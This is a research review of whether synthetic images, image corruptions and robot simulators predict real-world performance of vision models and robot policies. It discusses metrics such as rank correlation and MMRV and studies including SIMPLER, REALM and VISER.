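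Even when renders match photographs in shape and pose, other differences can affect a network's accuracy. In *Beyond Photo Realism for Domain Adaptation from Synthetic Data*, Schlachter, DeFanti and colleagues (2019) scanned 25 toys and rendered them to line up with existing photographs pixel by pixel. A network trained on photographs classified 95.0% of test photographs correctly, compared with 74.7% for the same network trained on the best plain renders. Training on ten versions of each render, retouched by neural networks, raised this to 87.3%, although the retouching exaggerated edges and shadows and made the pictures look less realistic. The experiment varied the training images rather than the test images, but it suggests that how realistic a render looks to a person is a poor guide to whether it can replace a photograph.

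### Synthetic corruptions and real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in ordinary weather. They first tested the models on Cityscapes pictures altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at the third of five severities. They then tested the same models on ACDC, which has photographs of similar streets in fog, rain and snow and at night. They scored the models by the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the types of object.

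The table shows how closely the models' scores on altered pictures followed their scores on photographs. The ranges in the last column are approximate 95% confidence intervals, calculated as if the 26 model combinations the study lists for Cityscapes were independent.

| Altered pictures | Photographs | Correlation | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
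| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions can reliably substitute for real ones when comparing models. The result for snow supports this, even though the synthetic snow looks quite different from real snow to a person.

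The figure for night is low because the brightness corruption in ImageNet-C makes pictures lighter. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's published code, the third severity adds 0.3 to each pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, so a dark car at 0.2 becomes mid-grey at 0.5. At night the same car would be darker, and the picture would also contain sensor noise and glare from headlights. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether software that darkens pictures could predict performance at night.

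Fog is a fairer comparison, so the weak correlation there is more worrying. ImageNet-C's fog doesn't thicken with distance as real fog does, which may explain the weak correlation. Synthetic frost, which lays a semi-transparent picture of ice over the scene, correlated more strongly with real fog than synthetic fog did, but the ranges overlap, so that difference could be chance.

As with the chess scenes, even a correlation of 0.867 doesn't show how large the loss is.

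### Does the average mostly reflect good models?

Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the models' scores, not their losses. A model that outlines cars well in clear weather will usually outline them fairly well in fog too, so scores can correlate even when losses don't. The invented example below shows how much the two correlations can differ.

| Model | Clean | Synthetic fog | Real fog | Synthetic loss | Real loss |
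|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 56 | 10 | 24 |
| B | 70 | 56 | 50 | 14 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 36 | 10 | 24 |
| D | 50 | 36 | 30 | 14 | 20 |

Models' scores in synthetic and real fog have a correlation of 0.95. But the drops in score caused by fog have a correlation of −1, so anyone who chose the model with the smallest drop in synthetic fog would get the one with the largest drop in real fog.

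Differences in overall model quality probably explain some of the 0.759 correlation. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), which covers 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, found that models that scored better on clean images tended to do better on corrupted ones. The link was strong for detectors and less clear for segmentation models. Transformer-based models were also more robust to corruption than convolutional ones, so part of the correlation may come from the difference between these two architectures.

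But general model quality can't fully explain the high correlations, because it would have made the correlations for fog and night high too. Moderate brightening probably does little harm, so a model's score on brightened images should be close to its score on clean ones, yet the brightness score predicted performance at night poorly. Agnihotri and colleagues could settle the question by correlating the drops in score from clean images instead of the scores themselves.

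### Robustness after allowing for clean accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, did make an allowance for clean accuracy. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions, and used 78 ordinary models to work out what accuracy to expect on a harder set of pictures from a given accuracy on the standard ones. They call any accuracy beyond this expectation effective robustness:

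*ρ* = *a*₂ − *β*(*a*₁)

Here *a*₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard pictures, *a*₂ is its accuracy on the harder ones, and *β* is the curve fitted to the ordinary models. If ordinary models that score 80% on the standard pictures usually score 68% on the harder ones, a model that scores 80% and 71% has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points. A second model that scores 85% and 74% makes fewer mistakes on the harder pictures, but its effective robustness is zero if the curve predicts 74% for a model with its standard score.

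One of the harder sets was ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. For ordinary models, standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Among the remaining models, which had extra training data or training meant to make them robust, effective robustness to synthetic corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions for other sets of unaltered pictures, including ObjectNet's household photographs.

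Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average of all corruptions, but none was consistently good. Training a model on brightened or blurred pictures didn't give it much effective robustness on new photographs. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped across several test sets, and not always.

These findings are consistent with the 0.759 because Taori and colleagues removed the effect of clean accuracy and Agnihotri and colleagues did not. Clean accuracy predicts accuracy on new photographs so well that raw scores on two harder tests can agree closely even if the tests have little else in common.

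ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs chosen slightly differently from those in ImageNet, with no added fog or noise, so there is little reason to expect a model that handles noise well to do unusually well on it. Comparing synthetic snow with real snow tests more directly whether an alteration imitates a real condition.

Training a classifier on noisy pictures can raise its score on synthetic noise without improving its performance on new photographs. Many of the models Taori and colleagues tested were trained this way, whereas the street-scene models were all trained on the same clean photographs. A corruption test is therefore more useful for choosing between models with ordinary training than for judging one trained to handle similar corruptions.

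### Current VLMs on rendered worksites

Perrault, Takiar and colleagues (2026), in *RealityBench*, tested much newer models. They used the 3D program Blender to render scenes of rooftop solar installation and vehicle repair as a phone might photograph them. In 15% of the pictures the camera focuses on the wrong place, and in another 15% the hand holding it shakes. They compared 22 VLMs on renders and real photographs using three questions:

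- What length does a tape measure show? (133 readings from 84 photographs)
- Which side of a car is visible? (117 photographs)
- How severe is the damage to a car? (63 photographs)

The models' rankings on renders correlated with their rankings on photographs at between 0.63 and 0.79, with the lowest correlation for damage. The order of difficulty of the questions was also the same in both, with the tape measure hardest and the side of the car easiest. This is the best evidence so far that renders can be used to rank current VLMs, although the questions involve reading and judging more than naming objects.

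General ability may again account for much of the agreement, because the models range from small ones that could run on a phone to GPT-6 Astra and the correlations use their raw scores. The real tape measure was also held against different objects, such as tables and monitors, instead of solar panels.

In the rendered images, models judged upright tape measures to be tilted 75% of the time, and did so more often when the camera was tilted. This error would matter to robots, but Perrault and colleagues did not test for it in real photographs, so it remains unconfirmed there.

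### AI-generated test pictures

Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI-generated images can help to choose a vision model for a drone in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*. In one test, models had to find debris on roads. An image generator, Nano Banana Pro, added debris to frames from real drone videos, and people checked the results and drew boxes around the debris. The researchers compared the models' F1 scores on 200 of these images with their scores on 76 photographs of real debris. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

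| Model | F1, photographs | F1, generated | False alarms per photograph | False alarms per generated picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.542 | 0.443 | 1.55 | 2.66 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | 1.91 | 10.24 |

The four models rank in the same order on the photographs and the generated pictures. Gemini's lead is too large to be chance, but the order of the other three is less certain. The generated pictures lowered Gemini's score by about 0.08 and Rex-Omni's by about 0.21. Rex-Omni found about as many real pieces of debris per picture in both sets but raised five times as many false alarms on the generated ones. An engineer who tested it only on generated pictures might spend weeks trying to reduce false alarms that are much less common in photographs.

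In another test, detectors ranked differently on generated pictures than on photographs. Zhi and colleagues tested how well four detectors found people and vehicles in 1,610 real drone photographs and 446 generated pictures of scenes such as illegal parking and water rescues. Faster R-CNN came first on the photographs, with an average precision of 20.5 out of 100, and last on the generated pictures, with 26.4. RF-DETR rose from second place on the photographs, with 19.1, to first on the generated pictures, with 39.1. The order on the photographs is uncertain because the four scores were within about two points and the paper doesn't report how much of that difference could be chance. But RF-DETR led the runner-up by nearly 8 points on the generated pictures, which is larger than any gap between detectors on the photographs.

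The generated set had too few small objects. In three of the five scenarios, about 1% or less of the generated objects were as small as the smallest quarter of those in the company's own photographs of the same kinds of scene. That may be why every detector scored higher on the generated pictures, although Zhi and colleagues didn't test this. A generator that always draws mugs large and near the camera would similarly hide how hard it is to recognise a mug across the room.

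Other comparisons also find that the ranking of models changes less than their scores between synthetic images and photographs. In *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026), VLMs agreed with people less often about 50 synthetic street scenes than about 50 photographs, but the ranking of the models was the same. *What's in Common?* (2025) found that synthetic scenes were generally harder than photographs. The gap was smaller for weaker models, which may be a floor effect. The synthetic scenes also included oddities such as a rubber duck as big as a remote control, so their rendering was not the only unfamiliar thing about them.

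The size of a loss can depend on which version of an image generator made the pictures. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a benchmark about everyday culture, tested the VLM Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on pictures of the same concepts from three sources. The model scored 78% with photographs from the web, 55% with pictures from Gemini 2.0 Flash Image, and 76% with pictures from its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Switching to the newer generator reduced the apparent loss from 23 points to 2.

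When RoboStressBench edited difficult conditions into pictures, the Qwen models lost 30% to 38% of their correct answers. A different image editor might have produced a quite different loss. To find out how much of the loss would occur in photographs, someone would have to stage a sample of the scenes and photograph each one with and without the difficult condition.

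## Do simulated robot tests predict which conditions defeat real robots?

Simulated tests can often show which of several policies will do best on a real robot, but there is much less evidence that they show which conditions will do the most harm. The best evidence comes from a 2024 study in which moving the camera or changing the table's surface pattern did the most harm both in simulation and on real robots. However, incorrect shadows in the simulator, or a simulated arm that moves slightly differently from the real one, can change success rates by more than the condition being tested.

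### Three measures of agreement

Sim-to-real correlation is how closely scores in simulation follow scores on real robots, across policies or conditions. The Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how close the pairs of scores come to a straight line:

*r* = Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*) / √[Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)² · Σ(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*)²]

*R*ᵢ is policy *i*'s success rate on the real robot, *S*ᵢ is its success rate in simulation, and *R̄* and *S̄* are the averages over all policies. A value of 1 means the real and simulated success rates fall exactly on a rising line when plotted against each other, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

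Rank correlation uses only the order of the policies. For *n* policies with no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/[*n*(*n*² − 1)], where *d* is the difference between a policy's real and simulated ranks.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out weaknesses in both Pearson and rank correlation. Pearson correlation can be low even when a simulator ranks the policies correctly, because the relationship between simulated and real results may be curved. It can also change a lot by chance when all the policies are about equally good. Rank correlation treats every swap in the order of two policies alike, whether they differ by 1 point or by 40.

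The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how well a simulator ranks policies by their real success rates. If the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates; otherwise it is zero. MMRV averages each policy's largest violation over all policies, so lower is better.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real rank | Simulated rank | Largest violation |
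|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 0.1 |

In this example, the simulator ranks C above B, although B's real success rate is 0.1 higher. MMRV is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.067, while the Pearson correlation is 0.84 and the rank correlation is 0.5. If C's real success rate were 0.2, the rank correlation would still be 0.5, but MMRV would rise to 0.267, because choosing C over B based on the simulator would then lower the real success rate by 0.4.

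None of the three measures accounts for the level of the scores. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained ten versions of a policy in simulation, then tested them in altered simulated scenes and on a real robot. When the task was to hit a block with a hammer, the ten versions' simulated and real scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.96, but the best version succeeded in 49% of simulated attempts and only 11.5% of real ones.

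The same measures can compare conditions instead of policies, based on how much each condition lowers a single policy's performance. A benchmark of degrading conditions needs this comparison, but few researchers have made it.

### What SIMPLER predicted

SIMPLER, a simulator by Li, Hsu and colleagues, tests policies trained on data from real robots. To make the simulated arm move like the real one, the researchers replayed recorded commands and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm followed the recorded path. To make the simulated images look like the real ones, they put a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

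The SIMPLER study compared six policies on three groups of tasks, such as picking up a Coke can. Its simulated results tracked the real ones closely, with an average MMRV of 0.056 and Pearson correlation of 0.924. Averaging results over many randomly altered scenes, without trying to match the real one, gave weaker agreement, with values of 0.143 and 0.778. Some of the agreement was easy to achieve because three of the six policies were the same model at different stages of training, and one of those, from the very beginning of training, did badly both in simulation and in reality.

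The team also tested two policies in simulation and on the real robot while making the same kinds of changes to the background, lighting, distractors, table surface and camera position. Camera position and table surface mattered a lot both in simulation and on the real robot, while lighting and distractors mattered little. A new plain table colour lowered success by an average of 4% on the real robot and 2% in simulation, while a new pattern lowered it by 25% and 24%.

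Simulation correctly predicted which of two policies would be more affected by a change in a real robot arm's appearance. In simulation, Octo-Base never succeeded with the arm's original colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of attempts with one of the adjusted versions. The other policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the arm's appearance. Li, Hsu and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again dropped more. They ran this test after the simulations, so they couldn't have adjusted the simulator to fit the result. But the test covered only one task, and few household robots will have their arms covered in this way.

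### REALM and MolmoSpaces

*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) checked a simulator against a real robot under more varied conditions. The researchers simulated the robot arm and table in their laboratory and ran nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated rollouts, with three models, seven tasks and five perturbations. They gave partial credit for each stage of a task. For example, putting a mug in a box has five stages: reach the mug, grasp it, lift it, bring it close to the box and get it inside. A robot that lifts the mug and then drops it scores 0.6.

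Real and simulated scores were strongly correlated, both overall and under each perturbation. The scores also had similar levels, which a correlation alone does not show. All the correlations were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but that is little evidence of their strength, because a correlation of only 0.12 would reach p < 0.001 in a test that treats 800 pairs as independent.

If the 800 pairs were evenly spread, there were also fewer than eight for each combination of model, task and perturbation. That is enough to check general trends but not to predict, for example, whether a particular model will fail to stack cubes when the camera moves. REALM also compared average scores, whereas Leclerc and colleagues rebuilt individual rendered scenes to see whether the same failures recurred.

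They then used the simulator alone to rank 15 perturbations, 14 of them from the ★-Gen scheme. Unfamiliar objects had the largest effect, followed by new object positions and distractors. Camera position came eighth, lighting 14th, and blur and contrast last.

This ranking doesn't show exactly which conditions do the most harm, because the measure of effect counts gains as well as losses, and moving the camera sometimes raised scores. Chance also affects the measure, because each average came from 25 rollouts. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.35, two sets of 25 under identical conditions would typically differ by about 0.10. The purely visual perturbations had effects of 0.12 or more, so the smallest may be largely noise.

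Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces*, compared policies on a much larger collection of more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes. For picking up objects, they took real success rates from 752 tasks in RoboArena, a network of laboratories that test robot policies. Simulated and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98. Correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials.

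These figures are good evidence that policies that are better at picking things up in MolmoSpaces will usually be better in reality. They don't show whether the same conditions lower success rates in both settings, because the comparison was between policies. Kim, Pumacay and colleagues varied the conditions only in simulation. Blocking the wrist camera cut the success rate of the policy π0.5 to 2%, and blocking the external camera cut it to 20%. Changing the light's brightness had little effect. Anyone with the same robot could check the camera result by covering each lens in turn.

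### When a renderer gets shadows wrong

*Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents VISER, a benchmark with more realistic light and materials. It reports an average correlation of 0.92 with real robots, based on only two figures, 0.9988 for Octo on four tasks and 0.85 for OpenVLA on five. Each figure compares tasks for a single policy, so it shows whether the simulator identifies the harder tasks, but not whether it ranks policies or conditions correctly.

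Even that evidence is limited. With five tasks, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.13 to 0.99. Octo's simulated success rate was 0.5 on two tasks and 0.2 on the other two, so its near-perfect correlation mostly reflects the difference between two easier tasks and two harder ones.

VISER's ablations, which remove one feature of the rendering at a time, are more informative.

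| Task | Version | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Put a spoon on a towel | Simulation, no shadows | 12% |
| | Simulation, hard shadows | 0% |
| | Simulation, soft shadows | 49% |
| | Real robot | 42% |
| Put an eggplant in a pot | Simulation, no highlights | 10% |
| | Simulation, with highlights | 90% |
| | Real robot | 100% |

Shadows help a robot judge how far an object is above a surface. Suppose a lamp 30 cm wide is 1.5 m above a mug, and the robot holds the mug 10 cm above the table. The blurred edge of the mug's shadow is about 2 cm wide (30 × 10/150). As the robot lowers the mug to the table, the edge gets sharper and the shadow meets the base. A renderer that treats the lamp as a point draws a sharp edge at every height, and one that draws no shadow makes the mug appear to float.

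Highlights, the bright reflections on shiny surfaces, provide information about shape. The robot grasped the eggplant every time with or without highlights, but without them it usually failed to locate the opening of the pot.

The ablations don't completely isolate the effects of shadows and highlights. The version without shadows used SIMPLER's method of pasting in a background photograph. To remove the highlights, Zhu and colleagues made surfaces fully matte and non-metallic, which can also change how bright the pot looks. But the differences are large enough to show that rendering matters for these tasks.

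These errors seriously undermine simulated lighting tests. Suppose a test measures whether moving a lamp makes the spoon task harder. With hard shadows, success is already 0% before the lamp moves, so it can't fall further and the policy will appear perfectly robust. With no shadows, success can fall by at most 12 points. If the background is a photograph, its shadows stay in place when the simulated lamp moves. The test may then show little effect from lighting only because moving the lamp barely changed the image.

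A simulated robot should succeed as often as the real one under ordinary light before anyone uses the simulator to test difficult light. The simulator's designers should also photograph and render the same objects with the lamp in at least two positions, to check that the rendered shadows change as the real ones do.

### An independent comparison of simulators

The results for SIMPLER, REALM, MolmoSpaces and VISER come from their own designers, and other researchers have been less positive. Jain, Zhang and colleagues, who developed the competing benchmark PolaRiS, found that existing simulated benchmarks correlated poorly with real performance. On the five tasks that VISER's designers used for OpenVLA, SIMPLER's scores correlated at −0.27 with the real scores.

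*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) compares three simulators using the same five VLAs, with 11,800 simulated rollouts and 1,115 real ones on nine types of tabletop task. The four groups of perturbations are vision (blur, contrast and light), layout, language, and behaviour (here, unfamiliar objects). The first three columns of figures in the table are for vision only.

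| Simulator | Rank correlation, vision | Pearson correlation, vision | MMRV, vision | Average rank correlation, all groups tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.24 | 0.188 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.102 | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.046 | 0.70 |

SIMPLER has a slightly higher rank correlation than REALM for vision, but REALM's MMRV is less than half of SIMPLER's. The policies REALM misranked therefore mostly performed similarly on the real robot, so REALM would be the safer choice for picking a policy.

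Neither rank correlation is statistically significant. With five policies, only a perfect correlation is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Five policies can be ranked in 120 orders, so a random simulator order would exactly match or exactly reverse the real one with a probability of 2/120, or 1.7%. A correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction would have a probability of 10/120, or 8.3%. The probability of a correlation at least that strong rises to 23% for 0.7 and 35% for 0.6. The only perfect correlation in the comparison was VLA-Arena's for language.

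The real order is also uncertain, because each policy had only five real rollouts per task under each group of perturbations, or about 45 in total. If two policies both have a true success rate of 50%, their measured rates will typically differ by about 10 points by chance. More real trials would reduce this uncertainty, and *AutoEval* (2025) describes a way to run them with little human involvement. It also uses MMRV to compare the results with trials run by people.

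### Does the simulator reproduce the same weaknesses?

*A Practical Recipe* also compares how badly each group of perturbations affects the policies. It defines a policy's sensitivity to a group as

sensitivity = (best success rate − success rate under this group) / (best success rate − worst success rate)

where the best and worst rates are those under the different groups of perturbations. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of attempts under visual changes, 55% under language changes, 40% under layout changes and 20% with unfamiliar objects. Its sensitivities are 0, 0.125, 0.5 and 1. The table gives the averages over the five policies.

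| Test | Vision | Layout | Language | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | – |

REALM reproduced the real order of the four groups. VLA-Arena made layout look like the worst problem, and SIMPLER made visual changes look worse than language changes. REALM would therefore be the best guide to what to fix first, although the comparison used an altered version of it that moved the target objects more.

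But the profile doesn't measure how large the losses are. If another simulator gave the policy in the example success rates of 90%, 89%, 86% and 82%, its sensitivities would still be 0, 0.125, 0.5 and 1, although the gap between best and worst would be 8 points instead of 40. A value of 0 also doesn't mean that visual changes are harmless, because the formula leaves out the success rate with no perturbation. Since light, blur and contrast are all in one group, the profile can't show which of them harms the robot's performance.

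A policy trained on real pictures may do badly in simulation simply because rendered pictures look unfamiliar. Fine-tuning the policies, or training them a little further, on demonstrations recorded in REALM made the simulator's predictions more accurate. The policies' average rank correlation with the real results rose from 0.70 to 0.875, MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015, and the average error in their sensitivities fell from 0.11 to 0.04. However, some policies became worse at certain tasks, such as stacking a cube.

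Fine-tuning on ten demonstrations per task gave the closest match to the real robot's sensitivities. Five also helped, but 20 made the match worse than no fine-tuning. The paper's explanation is that the policies learned the simulated tasks too closely and became less sensitive to changes such as a reworded instruction. If so, the test could miss weaknesses it is meant to find. The best number of demonstrations probably varies between simulators, so someone using a different one would need some trials on a real robot to find it.

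### Is there a general order of harm?

The largest set of real trials suggests that distractors are a much bigger problem than lighting. Jin, Zhu and colleagues ran more than 10,000 trials on a real two-armed robot, using policies trained entirely in simulation. They changed the lighting, the tabletop surface, the target object or the number of distractors, one at a time. The table combines their results from five tasks for the policy trained with the most variation.

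| Condition | Successes | Success rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 61 of 120 | 50.8% | – |
| Lighting | 161 of 360 | 44.7% | 6.1 points |
| Target object | 149 of 360 | 41.4% | 9.4 points |
| Background | 136 of 360 | 37.8% | 13.1 points |
| Distractors | 91 of 360 | 25.3% | 25.6 points |

The loss from distractors is far too large to be due to chance, but the loss from lighting could be. The order of the conditions from most to least harmful also varied between tasks. When the robot had to put a cup on a coaster, distractors and a new background were about equally harmful, with success rates of 32% and 35%, and new lighting did slightly more harm than a new cup.

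This order doesn't hold for robots in general. In SIMPLER's real trials, a new table surface had a large effect and distractors had only a small one. The policies in those trials had learned from real data, and the distractors differed from those used by Jin, Zhu and colleagues, who added two, four or eight objects. Eight objects may well cause more trouble than two.

Lighting had a small effect in both studies and in the simulated tests of REALM and MolmoSpaces, but dimmer light can have a large one. Jin, Zhu and colleagues moved the lamps and changed their colours, but didn't test a series of darker levels. In the RoboLight experiments, halving the light cut a real robot's successes at stacking cubes from 14 of 20 attempts to 4. Sedlacek and colleagues suggest that their models coped with changes in light partly because they were trained on data with varied lighting, so a policy with less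 varied training may do worse.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues did not vary camera position in their real tests, although it was one of the two most harmful conditions in SIMPLER's. It may still matter, because varying the camera's position or the table's height during their training usually improved real performance more than varying the background or the light did.

A ranking of conditions also depends on how severe the tester makes each one. It would be more useful to report how severe each condition must be to cut the success rate in half. If that takes eight distractors or a 10-degree camera turn, someone whose robot has a fixed camera and works in a messy kitchen can tell that distractors are the bigger concern.

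### Errors of perception and errors of movement

A simulated robot can have the same success rate as a real one but fail for different reasons. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The missed grasp alone doesn't show whether the robot's estimate of the cup's position was out of date, the grasp didn't suit the cup, or the arm moved too late.

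Errors in simulated movement can cause a task to fail even when vision plays no part. In one SIMPLER test, a simulated arm replayed a real robot's recorded commands for picking up a Coke can, using joint settings taken from the real controller. The arm strayed from the recorded path and missed the can. In a separate test with policies, changing the adjusted joint settings made the simulated ranking of policies match the real one less closely, raising MMRV from 0.031 to 0.070 in one case and 0.100 in another.

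A simplified example shows how these errors affect a test of dim light. Suppose the robot must find the right mug and then grasp it, and its success rate is the product of the two probabilities.

| Test | Finds mug, bright | Grasps it, bright | Success, bright | Finds mug, dim | Grasps it, dim | Success, dim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 90% | 80% | 72% | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Simulator 1 | 90% | 40% | 36% | 60% | 40% | 24% |
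| Simulator 2 | 90% | 80% | 72% | 75% | 64% | 48% |

Simulator 1 reproduces the real robot's recognition perfectly, but its success rate falls by only 12 points in dim light, instead of 24, because the simulated gripper often drops the mug. The relative drop is a third in both cases, so comparing relative drops would solve the problem here. Simulator 2 matches the real success rate in both bright and dim light, but it shows only half the real loss in recognition. Bad grasps account for the rest of its drop in success, which can't be detected from success rates alone.

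Scoring each stage separately helps, as it did in VISER's eggplant task, and so does logging wrong-object grasps, as NVIDIA's RoboLab does.

Researchers can also compare how a policy processes real and simulated pictures of the same moment, which removes the physics of grasping from the test. Sedlacek and colleagues replayed the same movements in both settings and compared which parts of the pictures the policy π0 attended to. The similarity was 0.85 out of 1. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated pictures will produce some similarity.

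Comparing the movements that the policy chooses would be more useful. Suppose it reaches for the mug when shown a bright photograph, a dim photograph or a bright render, but reaches for the kettle when shown a dim render. The dim render must then differ from the dim photograph in a way that affects the policy's choice, and the render's designers can look for that difference before they conclude that the policy fails in dim light.
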